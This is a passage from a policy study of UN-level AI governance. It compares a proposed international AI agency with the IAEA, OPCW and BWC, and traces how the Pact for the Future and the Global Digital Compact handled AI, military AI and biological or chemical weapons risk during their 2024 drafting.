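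*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a sceptical study of AI governance, argues that there is a more basic problem with copying the IAEA, whose strength rests on physical verification. Its inspectors count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of nuclear material, and they don't have to be as capable as the people they inspect. AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count, and whoever tests a model does need comparable ability. Unless an "IAEA for AI" solved this problem, it would have the agency's structure but not the knowledge its authority depends on.

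Biological uplift is an example of the difficulty. The eight-week trial could not establish whether AI had helped the novices. An agency would have to answer the same question for each new model, and companies now release new models every few weeks.

The IAEA also works only where governments let it. On 14 September 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's General Conference that it had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran. Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* reports him saying that the inspectors had verified nothing on the ground there for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June.

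| Precedent | What it controls | Who holds it | What outsiders can check | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC and OPCW | Toxic chemicals and their precursors | Mostly private industry | Plants, stocks and official declarations | Member States |
| Gene-splicing limits of 1975 | Risky experiments | Research laboratories | Containment measures | Laboratories and their funders |
| BWC | Biological agents and toxins | Laboratories, companies and governments | No routine inspection; States report on themselves | Member States, for a very small support unit |
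| NPT and IAEA | Nuclear material and facilities | Mostly States | Material, equipment and traces in the environment | Member States |
| A possible AI agency | AI models and the chips behind them | A few companies, or anyone if the model is downloadable | Chips and data centres; a model's abilities only through testing | Undecided |

Funding is the least developed part of the comparison. The IAEA and the OPCW can employ inspectors because their member States pay regular contributions. In discussing an AI agency, the Advisory Body gave no budget and did not consider whether AI companies should contribute. It mentioned one failed attempt to share resources, an early plan to pool nuclear fuel for peaceful use. Its members preferred CERN, the European physics laboratory where countries pool money, talent and equipment, as a model for sharing the benefits of AI. They added that AI would need a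 less centralised arrangement.

### Six functions, and a model without inspectors

The Advisory Body listed six functions that a future agency could have:

1. developing and promoting standards and norms for AI safety;
2. monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace and security, or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law;
3. receiving and investigating reports of incidents or misuse, and reporting on serious breaches;
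4. verifying compliance with international obligations;
5. coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies after AI safety incidents;
6. promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI.

If someone used a chatbot to plan a biological or chemical attack, an agency with these functions could investigate how the chatbot had helped and coordinate part of the response. It could also monitor models with advanced biological skills as a potential threat to peace and security.

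The members said these functions could draw on the experience of "relevant agencies", and named the IAEA, the OPCW, CERN, the UN's aviation and shipping organisations, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The BWC is a treaty and has no agency. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which compares several such regimes, describes the BWC as relying on States' commitments and voluntary information sharing, in contrast to the central bodies that carry out nuclear and chemical inspections. An AI agency can learn very little from the BWC about verification or enforcement. The treaty's experience with reporting is more useful, though mostly as a warning, because many States do not submit their yearly reports.

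The members may have realised this, because their two-page box on the lessons of past institutions omits both the BWC and the OPCW. The box uses climate science to show the value of a shared scientific understanding. Civil aviation enforces its standards by restricting access to markets, so an aircraft cleared to leave New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money-laundering, has no treaty behind it and relies on peer review and the damage that a bad assessment does to a country's reputation. The IAEA and a board that watches for financial crises are the box's examples of monitoring severe risks.

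These civilian arrangements could be more practical than the weapons treaties for preventing AI misuse. A country could bar a company from selling an AI model there until the company passed an agreed test for biological risk, and no inspector would have to enter a foreign laboratory. But restricting sales would not control a free model that anyone can download from abroad.

### Thresholds that leave out weapons

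The members also suggested three thresholds that might lead governments to create an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or State, and any indication of "superintelligence".

None of these conditions addresses the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. A chatbot that gave a terrorist useful laboratory advice could be under its developer's full control, easy to trace to that company and far from superintelligent, so the attack might kill a great many people without meeting any of the three. The members wrote only that thresholds "could include" these examples, and a mass attack would surely count as AI's risks becoming more serious. But the examples all concern AI escaping human authority, while the weapons regimes in the same discussion deal with people who misuse a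 technology that is working as intended.

The thresholds are also vague. In September 2026 President Donald Trump announced that US government documents would use the term "super intelligence" in place of "AI", 정 reported from the General Assembly (*뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, 2026). Governments are unlikely to agree on when a system has reached superintelligence if they can't agree on what the term means.

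The Advisory Body warned that because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late. It suggested that experts watch for emerging threats and that the proposed scientific panel commission research on when an agency might become necessary. Governments would still make any formal decision to create one.

### Why the Advisory Body did not recommend an agency

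The members gave two main reasons. During their consultations they found that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They also wanted something achievable within a year.

Such an agency would also have faced a legal obstacle, because inspectors can only check compliance with existing rules. The OPCW verifies that States keep the promises they made in the CWC. No comparable global treaty on AI existed, and neither the BWC nor the CWC specifies how a government should test a commercial AI model.

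In November 2024, Carme Artigas, one of the Advisory Body's two chairs, gave a further reason not to create an international AI agency. *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency* (Burleigh, 2024) reports her view that many treaties and organisations already cover the relevant areas and that a new body would require a huge reorganisation. She cited the Geneva Convention for defence and the UN's intellectual property agency. Her argument is weaker for biological weapons, because the treaty that bans them has no organisation to carry out the ban.

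### Researchers for and against, 2025–2026

The proposal predated the Advisory Body. In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Carnegie paper predicted that several overlapping institutions would emerge instead of a single agency.

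Researchers kept working on the idea after the members had set it aside. Several draft treaties existed by March 2025, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists some of them. The campaign group PauseAI wanted an international AI safety agency. Tolga Bilge proposed a safety and cooperation commission, and Miotti and Wasil proposed a UN treaty with an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical regimes as the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules, because both combine legal obligations with technical inspection. Robinson's 2025 plan, described in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), had the most specific timetable. The United States and China would begin negotiating immediately, and the UN would convene a first version of the agency by 2028.

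*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects several objections from critics. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and AI develops faster than international institutions respond. Governments also do not agree about the danger of AI the way they agreed about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the proposal against the objection that governments do not agree on the risk. It argues that independent evaluations could supply the missing evidence, for instance by showing how far a given model increases a malicious person's biological capabilities. This is one of the few places in the debate about an agency where the argument relies partly on biological misuse.

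Other researchers have looked for something physical to inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the IAEA's practice of checking whether a country's declaration is correct and complete. For AI, inspectors would check what a declared data centre had been used for and then look for undeclared ones. Such checks could help verify a limit on training very large models, but they would be much less useful for detecting whether a customer was using a finished model to plan a chemical attack.

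### Governments and companies in late 2026

The United States, home of the leading AI companies, is the largest political obstacle. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his country totally rejected any attempt to control AI, and that existing law could deal with problems. At the same meeting Guterres recalled that Cold War rivals had accepted the need to manage a shared existential risk, and asked for a similar effort on AI. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted countries to pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, 정 reported. His proposal is closer to CERN than to the IAEA. It would spread the benefits of AI, but also any strong biological capabilities the model had.

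The companies have been more open to international rules than their government, although not all of them want a UN agency. On 21 September OpenAI called for the United States to lead a global effort on standards, according to eNCA's *OpenAI calls for US to lead global effort on AI standards* (2026). Two days later Altman asked the Security Council for international standards, quick reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also urged global cooperation. Both men warned of AI getting into the wrong hands, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

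Altman apparently went further in private. He told OpenAI staff in October that he preferred a body like the IAEA, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which relies on a report in The Information. Developers whose models reached a certain level of ability would have to accept international inspection. Altman also said that OpenAI must not fall behind in the meantime. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a standards body of their own, but disagreed over whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

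Guterres's proposal has changed since 2023. That year, he said he would react favourably to a new UN agency and suggested the IAEA as a model, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. These measures overlap with the Advisory Body's six functions, but the news reports of his call do not name an institution to carry them out.

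The next day he told the Security Council that the framework needed "credible and independent oversight". He warned that military AI capabilities were within reach of non-State armed groups and could amplify risks in cyberspace, outer space and the life sciences, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He mentioned the life sciences only briefly, but renewed the call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

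The United States had chosen a different approach. In September, Trump and a group of technology executives had concluded an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so any negotiations on his framework will take place under his successor.

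## The Pact for the Future: biological risk and AI under separate actions

On 22 September 2024, three days after the launch of the Advisory Body's final report, the UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future as resolution 79/1. Governments negotiated the Pact, unlike the report, which outside experts wrote, so the Pact shows what governments were willing to promise one another. The official edition, *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (United Nations, 2024), contains 56 actions on development, peace and security, science and technology, young people, and the reform of international institutions. Its two annexes are the Global Digital Compact, which deals with civilian AI, and a declaration on future generations.

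Action 26 of the Pact covers biological and chemical weapons, and Action 27 covers military AI. Neither action connects AI with biological or chemical weapons.

### What the Pact commits governments to

The Pact is a General Assembly resolution of a kind that can only recommend action to member States, although most of its promises follow the words "We decide to", which sound binding. Governments did not sign or ratify it as they would a treaty, and a State that ignores it faces no penalty. It does not change the obligations of parties to the weapons treaties. The Pact's requests to the Secretary-General have more practical effect, because his staff work for the member States and have to respond.

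Russia's representative, Mr Vershinin, told the Assembly that the Pact was "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that", and that new obligations could come only from later negotiations between governments, according to the official record, the United Nations' *3rd plenary meeting* (2024). Russia opposed the text and had reason to play it down, but it was right that the Pact itself created no new legal obligations.

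The exact wording still matters because diplomats reuse it. They can get a phrase into the next resolution more easily if governments have already accepted it, and less easily if governments have deleted it.

### How governments negotiated and adopted it

Antje Leendertse and Neville Gertze, the ambassadors of Germany and Namibia to the UN, led the negotiations as co-facilitators and circulated the first version, called the zero draft, on 26 January 2024. IISD's *Co-facilitators Present Zero Draft of Pact for the Future, Roadmap for Talks* reports that they based it on consultations in December and more than 80 written submissions, and that they admitted they could not include every issue. The timetable that the United Nations (2024) sent to delegations scheduled the first reading to start on 6 February, with three minutes for each country's general comments and five for a statement on behalf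 of a group. The fourth revision of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) is dated 13 September, nine days before the Assembly adopted the text.

Russia complained that these were not real negotiations. Vershinin said delegations had never sat down together to negotiate the text paragraph by paragraph, and that the coordinators had included provisions dictated mainly by Western countries. Mexico's representative replied that delegations had held many rounds of negotiations. Both accounts could be true, since co-facilitators can consult governments for months and still decide alone what goes into each draft. Some delegations had broken the silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless somebody objects before a deadline.

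On the morning of the adoption, Russia proposed an amendment on behalf of Belarus, Nicaragua and itself. As Vershinin described it, the amendment emphasised non-interference in countries' internal affairs, decision-making by governments, and less duplication in the UN's work. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against the motion, and China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among the states that abstained. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, so the 143 votes show opposition to the amendment and are only a rough guide to support for the Pact.

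Russia had announced that if its amendment failed, it would dissociate itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact, especially on disarmament, the participation of non-governmental organisations in the UN, and the UN's human rights office. Vershinin did not specify which disarmament provisions Russia rejected. The objection matters for the clauses on biological weapons because Russia, a party to the BWC, has distanced itself from a text that promises to strengthen the convention.

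### Action 25: nuclear weapons

In Action 25, governments recommitted themselves to eliminating all nuclear weapons, but they named removing the danger of nuclear war as the immediate goal. They also promised to honour existing assurances against the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons, prevent any erosion of international norms, and seek faster progress on their disarmament and non-proliferation obligations. They reaffirmed every country's right to peaceful nuclear energy.

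Action 25 does not mention AI, either in the command of nuclear forces or as an aid to someone trying to build a weapon.

Earlier versions put more pressure on the countries that have nuclear weapons. In the draft of 14 May (Rev.1), governments would have called on the nuclear-weapon States to prevent any use of their weapons and to discuss further cuts in their arsenals. The adopted action does not address the nuclear-weapon States as a group.

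### Action 26: chemical and biological weapons

Governments opened Action 26 by declaring any use of chemical and biological weapons unacceptable "by anyone, anywhere and under any circumstances", wording that covers terrorists and lone attackers as well as armies. They called for full compliance with the relevant treaties and said they were determined to strengthen the BWC, the only weapons treaty named in the action. They may have thought the CWC needed less attention because it already has inspectors and an organisation to run it.

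Four of the eight clauses that follow concern weapons of mass destruction. In clause (b), governments promised to pursue a world free of chemical and biological weapons and to ensure that those responsible for any use "are identified and held accountable". The clause does not mention the Secretary-General's roster of investigators, which would be an obvious way to identify the culprits.

In clause (c), governments undertook to improve their processes for anticipating, preventing and preparing for "emerging and evolving biological risks", whether natural, accidental or deliberate, and for coordinating their response. The clause is broad enough to cover a disease designed with AI, but it does not identify the processes, who should improve them, or by when. Grouping attacks with natural outbreaks is practical because doctors and laboratories have to respond before they know which they are facing.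 But it also lets a government claim to have carried out the clause by improving its influenza surveillance, without doing anything about weapons. Before the summit, the United Nations' *Summit of the Future 2024*, a short guide to the expected results, had listed measures to coordinate on natural and deliberate biological threats. Clause (c) meets that expectation only in general terms.

Clause (d) contains the most ambitious promise. Governments agreed to "identify, examine and develop effective measures, including possible legally binding measures", to strengthen the international norms against the development, production, transfer, stockpiling and use of biological weapons. The BWC has no verification body, and a binding measure could create one, but governments agreed only that such measures were "possible". The new body's laboratory inspectors would not normally examine chatbots. A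 rule requiring governments to test AI models for biological risk could also fit under "development", but nothing in the clause suggests that the negotiators had this in mind.

In clause (e), a single line, governments promised to strengthen measures to stop non-State actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. It comes closest to addressing the misuse problem, because making a weapon with a chatbot's advice is a way of acquiring one. However, the clause does not mention AI or any other technology, or refer to Security Council resolution 1540, which already obliges every State to act against such acquisition. A government that had fully carried out resolution 1540 could reasonably say that clause (e) required nothing more of it.

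The other clauses concern conventional weapons, such as small arms and mines, and the UN's disarmament machinery (the UN and treaty bodies where States negotiate limits on weapons). The May draft of clause (a) recommended holding a fourth special session of the General Assembly on disarmament, which would have been a natural place for governments to discuss AI and weapons of mass destruction together. In the adopted text, governments agreed only to recommend work by the General Assembly that "could support preparation of" such a session.

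### Action 27: new technologies and military AI

The title of Action 27 is a promise to seize the opportunities of new and emerging technologies and address "the potential risks posed by their misuse". Its five clauses cover:

- an arms race in outer space;
- autonomous weapons;
- the digital divide between countries;
- military uses of AI;
- the Secretary-General's reports on new technologies.

Only clause (d) mentions AI by name. In it, governments agreed to "continue to assess" the risks and opportunities of military applications of AI throughout their life cycle, in consultation with relevant stakeholders. The clause covers an army's targeting software but not a commercial chatbot that helps a private person make a poison, because that is not a military use in the ordinary sense. A government's use of AI in a secret biological weapons programme is a harder case, since one could call it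 a military application, but the clause would only require governments to keep assessing the risk.

The clause on autonomous weapons is more detailed. It names a group of governmental experts as the forum for talks aimed at developing "an instrument, without prejudging its nature". It also recognises that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, fully applies to these weapons.

In clause (e), governments ask the Secretary-General to keep updating them through his regular report on science, technology, international security and disarmament. The report could cover both AI and biology, but the clause doesn't mention either.

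None of the five clauses deals with the misuse of civilian technology, despite the title. The September draft had an action on new technologies with the same title, followed by a separate action on the misuse of digital technologies and AI. The mismatch arose because the separate action was dropped in the last nine days while the title was kept.

### Clauses elsewhere in the Pact that could apply

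Action 23, on terrorism, contains a commitment that fits the misuse problem better than anything in Action 27. Governments agreed to address the threat from the misuse of new and emerging technologies "for terrorist purposes", and gave digital technologies and financial instruments as examples. AI chatbots are digital technologies, but the introduction to Action 23 is about propaganda, recruitment, money and materials, and does not mention weapons of mass destruction. Because the commitment is limited to terrorist purposes, it would not cover a poisoner with a private grudge.

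A diplomat could still combine this clause with clause (e) of Action 26 to argue that governments have implicitly promised to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, since they have promised to stop terrorists from misusing technology and to stop non-State actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The argument is reasonable, but it would affect what governments do only if they accepted it.

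The Pact's chapter on science and technology instead describes digital and emerging technologies, "including artificial intelligence", as significant enablers of sustainable development. The risks that governments listed are widening divides between and within countries, discrimination, and damage to human rights. They also agreed to support open-source technologies and open science, especially in developing countries, with no exception for AI models or biological data that could help somebody make a weapon.

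Action 30 in the same chapter calls on the private sector to respect human rights and "uphold ethical principles" when developing and using new technologies. This is the closest governments came in that chapter to asking AI companies to prevent misuse, and any company could agree to it without changing how it tests or releases its models.

### How the wording changed during 2024

Between January and September, the language on biological weapons became stronger and the language on AI became weaker.

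| Subject | Zero draft, 26 January | Rev.1, 14 May | Rev.2, 17 July | Rev.4, 13 September | Adopted text, 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological risks | Anticipate, coordinate and prepare; placed directly after AI | Same aim, but under disarmament | Adds "prevent" | Adds "in accordance with" the BWC | Drops that phrase, but promises elsewhere in the action to strengthen the BWC |
| New measures against biological weapons | None | None | Possible legally binding measures | Same | Same |
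| Weapons of mass destruction and non-State actors | Strengthen prevention | No clause | Strengthen prevention | Same | Same |
| Misuse of AI | General concern about non-State actors misusing new technology | Concern about malicious use of AI, including by non-State actors and terrorists | Concern about misuse of digital technologies, including AI | Same | No statement on misuse of AI |
| Military AI | Develop norms, rules and principles | Establish robust mechanisms, such as norms | Identify and address risks | Same | Continue to assess risks |
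| Autonomous weapons | Conclude a ban without delay | Conclude a ban by 2026 | Urgent discussions to develop an instrument | Adds "without prejudging its nature" | Same |
| Biotechnology | Explore measures on its military uses | Secretary-General to report on it | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Secretary-General Guterres published the New Agenda for Peace, a policy paper on international security, in July 2023. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) welcomed his recommendations for preventing hostilities on land, at sea, in space and in cyberspace. The May version of the chapter on peace and security still included the phrase "building on" them. Actions 25 to 27 of the adopted Pact do not mention the New Agenda.

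The zero draft of the Pact covered AI and biological risk in consecutive paragraphs of a section on new technologies. The paragraph on AI proposed stronger oversight and a set of international norms for military uses. The next paragraph covered natural, accidental and deliberate releases of biological agents, as well as biotechnology and human enhancement in the military domain. Neither paragraph referred to the other, but the section's introduction warned that non-State actors, including terrorists, could misuse new developments in science and technology.

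In the May draft, the co-facilitators separated biological risk from AI. They moved biological risk to the disarmament action and grouped AI with information and communications technology. The change helped biological risk by placing it next to the weapons treaties, but governments that wanted to discuss AI-designed pathogens would have to work across two actions.

The same draft expressed concern about "malicious use" of AI, including by non-State actors and for terrorist purposes. This was the clearest recognition in these drafts that private people might use AI for hostile ends. But the measures listed below this passage mostly addressed cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and military AI, and none addressed weapons of mass destruction.

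The July draft, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future Rev.2* (2024), no longer mentioned non-State actors in connection with AI, but its disarmament action now included the clause on stopping them from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. That clause had been in the zero draft, at the end of a paragraph on nuclear weapons, but was missing from the May version. The July draft also introduced the promise on possible legally binding measures against biological weapons. Both additions survived unchanged in substance.

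The May draft would have had governments ask the Secretary-General to report on biotechnology, nanotechnology and human enhancement. The July draft dropped biotechnology from the list, and by September the co-facilitators had replaced the list with the general request that the Assembly adopted. That request allows the Secretary-General to cover biotechnology but does not require it.

The September draft would have had governments address biological risks "in accordance with" the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but the Assembly adopted the clause without those words. This was probably not a loss, because the BWC is about weapons and offers little guidance on natural outbreaks, and because the adopted Pact adds a promise to strengthen the treaty. The September draft had promised only to "uphold relevant agreements".

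The deletion of the separate action on misuse was more serious. In September it had six clauses. The four on cyber operations disappeared, and the other two moved to Action 27 in weaker forms. A promise to help countries deal with threats from the misuse of digital technologies became a promise to bridge digital divides, so that all States could use those technologies "safely and securely". The clause on military AI changed from "identify and address" to "continue to assess".

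The drafts do not record which governments asked for these changes. The pattern suggests that cyber operations were the main point of dispute and that the reference to AI misuse was dropped partly because it was in the same action. One of the deleted clauses praised the existing voluntary norms for State behaviour online, and the next allowed for additional ones, which looks like an unstable compromise between governments that wanted new rules and those that did not. But a dispute over cyber operations would not explain the weaker wording on military AI, so some governments probably objected to the earlier wording on that subject as well.

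### Complex global shocks and the emergency platform

In a 2023 policy brief, Guterres also proposed an "emergency platform", an arrangement that the UN would activate to organise the response to a major worldwide crisis.

The zero draft encouraged the Secretary-General to develop procedures for an emergency platform and to convene it after a shock that affected several regions and needed a coordinated response. The May draft went further and requested that he convene platforms in future shocks and write the procedures in consultation with member States. In both drafts, the platform would not be a standing institution or change the powers of existing UN bodies. The May draft added that each platform would last for a limited period.

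Action 54 of the adopted Pact omits the platform. According to the UN text of the resolution, governments asked the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, within existing authorities and in consultation with member States. His proposals must support the bodies that already handle emergencies without duplicating their work. The zero draft had stressed that any decision to convene a platform must respect States' sovereignty, so governments had probably worried from the beginning about giving him too much discretion.

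Action 54 keeps a definition of a complex global shock. The event must severely disrupt "a significant proportion of countries and the global population" and affect several sectors, requiring a response from the whole of government and society. The May version referred only to the world's population, so the adopted test is slightly stricter. An armed conflict does not qualify by itself, although its wider effects might.

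An engineered disease that spread around the world would clearly meet this definition, whether or not its maker had used AI. A chemical attack on one city would meet it only if it caused disruption across much of the world, however many people it killed. A biological attack that health authorities contained early would not qualify. Action 54 is therefore relevant to the worst outcomes of biological misuse, but it has little bearing on prevention and almost none on chemical weapons.

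The loss of the platform matters most for coordination. After an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, health agencies would need to contain the disease, weapons investigators would want samples, and police would ask an AI company for its customer's records. A prepared procedure could have brought these groups together quickly. Action 54 still upholds the Secretary-General's role in convening governments and coordinating international organisations, so he could organise a similar response during a crisis, but without a procedure agreed in advance.

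### Follow-up, and a review in 2028

Governments agreed to carry out the Pact through "relevant, mandated intergovernmental processes, where they exist". This works for autonomous weapons, because Action 27 names the forum. For biological weapons, the obvious forum is the BWC. The clause on military AI names no forum, and the Pact assigns no process to deal with AI that helps somebody make a biological or chemical weapon.

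Actions 25 to 27, on disarmament and technology, contain no deadlines, and governments created no new body to monitor them. They do not seem to have come with new money either. On the day the Pact was adopted, the UN Secretariat listed the paragraphs that would or might need additional resources. One group of requests would cost between $1.5 million and $1.8 million in 2025. The list did not include Actions 25 to 27 or the action on global shocks.

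By late 2026, events in the forums responsible for these subjects were not encouraging. The NPT review conference had deadlocked in May, a setback for the goals of Action 25. In November, Guterres was still calling for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, weeks before the end-of-year deadline set in the May draft. The BWC's programme of meetings was about to end, with the next review conference still to come. The UN's new AI bodies, the Panel and the Dialogue, had started work, but they came from the Compact and did not cover military matters, so they could not take over the assessment of military AI promised in Action 27.

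Heads of State and Government will review all 56 actions in the Pact at the beginning of the General Assembly's 83rd session, in September 2028, four years after the Pact's adoption. The zero draft had called for a review by the end of the 80th session, in September 2026. Under that deadline, governments would already have had to account for their progress on biological risks and military AI.

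## The Global Digital Compact: AI risk without weapons

The Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, covers civilian AI, including the commercial chatbots that somebody might misuse to make a weapon. Governments did not promise to prevent such misuse, although the Compact was the obvious place to do so.

### The five objectives

Secretary-General Guterres proposed the Compact in a 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, according to the *Global Digital Compact* page of Digital Watch, a service that follows digital policy. The adopted text, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, has five objectives. Under the first, governments promised to connect the 2.6 billion people who were still offline, teach digital skills, and support free software, data and AI models. The second is to give poorer countries and small businesses a share in the digital economy. The third covers human rights, internet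 governance and protection from online abuse, and the fourth covers privacy and data sharing. The fifth is to improve international governance of AI. After most commitments, the text lists in brackets the Sustainable Development Goals they serve. These are the UN's 17 goals for 2030, on subjects such as poverty, health and education.

### How the AI objective describes risk

Governments promised a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to AI. The risks they had in mind were to sustainable development and to the well-being and rights of individuals. The only specific harms in this objective are damage to employment and to the environment. The description is broad enough to include an engineered disease, which would harm people's well-being, but an official working only from this text would start with job losses and power consumption.

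In the Compact's introduction, which is broader, governments recognised "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". The risk of biological misuse was already known, since the UN's own Advisory Body had warned about access to weapons of mass destruction nine months earlier. The Compact refers to the Advisory Body only once, in connection with the Body's idea for a global fund to help poorer countries use AI.

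The word "safety" appears once in the AI objective, where governments call on standards organisations to develop compatible AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. In a later paragraph, they promise to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems that preserve linguistic and cultural diversity. Governments also promise to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight, but they do not commit to testing models for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents.

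Under the same objective, governments mainly ask companies for investment. Their requests about corporate conduct are under the third objective, where they call on technology companies to assess how their products affect human rights and to publish reports that outsiders can audit. They also ask developers to build safeguards into the training of AI models, in a passage on harmful AI-generated content that gives hate speech and discrimination as examples. That request does not appear to be meant for laboratory instructions for a weapon, though a developer could extend it to them because they can also be AI-generated content.

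Human rights provide a better argument. A poison attack violates its victims' right to life, so a company that honestly assessed its model's effects on human rights would have to ask whether customers could use the model to kill people. But governments only "call on" companies to make such assessments. Companies can also endorse the Compact voluntarily, but endorsing it commits them to nothing specific about weapons.

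Governments wanted to develop open AI models by 2030 and make them easier for poorer countries to obtain. The adopted text defines digital public goods, including open AI models, as those that comply with applicable international laws and "do no harm". A July 2024 draft did not include this condition. A model that gave substantial help with biological weapons would arguably fail it, but the condition is part of a definition, and nobody is responsible for checking models against it.

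The Panel and the Dialogue began as two commitments in this objective. The Panel was to promote scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". Governments did not list subjects for these assessments, which could include studies of biological uplift. The Dialogue was to bring governments and other interested groups together alongside existing UN conferences. The July draft said the Panel's work could inform the Dialogue, but the adopted Compact does not connect the two. Governments settled the detailed rules in a separate resolution in 2025.

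### Searching the text for weapons

The words "biological", "chemical", "nuclear", "weapon" and "disarmament" do not appear anywhere in the adopted Compact. Neither does "terrorism".

The word "military" appears once in the Compact, in the fourth paragraph, where governments limited all its objectives, principles, commitments and actions to "the non-military domain". This does not clearly exclude a private person's misuse of a commercial chatbot, or a company's safeguards against it, since neither is military in the ordinary sense. But a government that preferred to keep biological and chemical weapons out of the Compact's scope could cite the phrase to argue that they belong in disarmament forums.

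"Security" also appears once, in the heading "Data privacy and security", above paragraphs about personal data. "Secure" is much more common, but it describes things like software, networks and online spaces. "Misuse" appears once, where governments acknowledged that gaps in data can lead to its misuse and misinterpretation.

The Compact comes closest to preparing for a biological emergency in its commitment to build open data systems for disaster early warning and crisis response. The July 2024 version linked this commitment only to the Sustainable Development Goal on cities. The final version adds the goal on health, which makes the commitment easier to apply to disease outbreaks, but it covers only data systems and does not address AI models or deliberate attacks.

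### What changed between April and September 2024

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia co-facilitated the negotiations. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April, did not mention biological or chemical weapons, though several of its provisions would have suited the subject. Governments would have declared that "the misuse and missed use of digital technologies harms all of us". The Panel would have reported every six months and given early warning where necessary. Government AI safety institutes would have taken part in the dialogue, which was to promote standards on "non-military AI safety". Some of these institutes, including the United Kingdom's, test models for dangerous biological and chemical abilities, so their staff could have raised the subject there.

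The first revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) followed on 15 May. It dropped the sentence on misuse, the six-monthly schedule and the early warnings, but the Panel's remit now covered "AI and Emerging Technologies" and included work on ways to reduce risks. Such a panel might have studied AI and biotechnology together, although "emerging technologies" in a digital agreement could have meant only digital ones. The co-facilitators replaced the dialogue with a contact group of government officials responsible for AI safety and governance.

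The second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), released on 26 June, made AI the Panel's only subject. The term "non-military", which had disappeared in May, returned in four places, three about cybersecurity and one about AI. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* lists these references among the notable additions but does not identify the governments behind them.

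The third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, made the largest change. The co-facilitators extended the non-military limit to the whole Compact. They also removed the reference to international humanitarian law, which the June draft had added, and the support for common AI safety standards and risk management. They removed a reference to risks to international peace and security as well, but it had concerned the manipulation of information rather than weapons.

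| Subject | Zero draft, 1 April | Rev.1, 15 May | Rev.2, 26 June | Rev.3, 11 July | Adopted text, 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-military limit | AI safety standards | None | Cybersecurity and AI | Whole Compact | Whole Compact |
| General statement on misuse of technology | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Panel's subject | AI | AI and emerging technologies | AI | AI | AI |
| Panel's reports | Every six months, with early warning | No fixed schedule | Yearly | No fixed schedule | No fixed schedule |
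| Who meets to discuss AI | Outside experts and AI safety institutes | Officials responsible for AI safety and governance | Member States, with input from others | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | Same |
| Common safety standards and risk management | Governments support them | Same | Same | Only a call to standards organisations | Same |

The co-facilitators put the third revision under a silence procedure, with a deadline of 16 July. According to the blog analysis *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), the UN did not officially publish this draft, which became known through a leak, and the objectors included the European Union, the G77 group of developing countries, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Despite the objections, the adopted text kept the non-military limit and did not restore the early warnings and common safety standards cut in July.

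The loss of early warning matters most for biological misuse. Because new models appear so often, a panel that could issue warnings between its regular reports could respond much better to a sudden jump in their abilities. Governments could still give the Panel that task elsewhere, but the Compact did not require them to.

### Requests from outside

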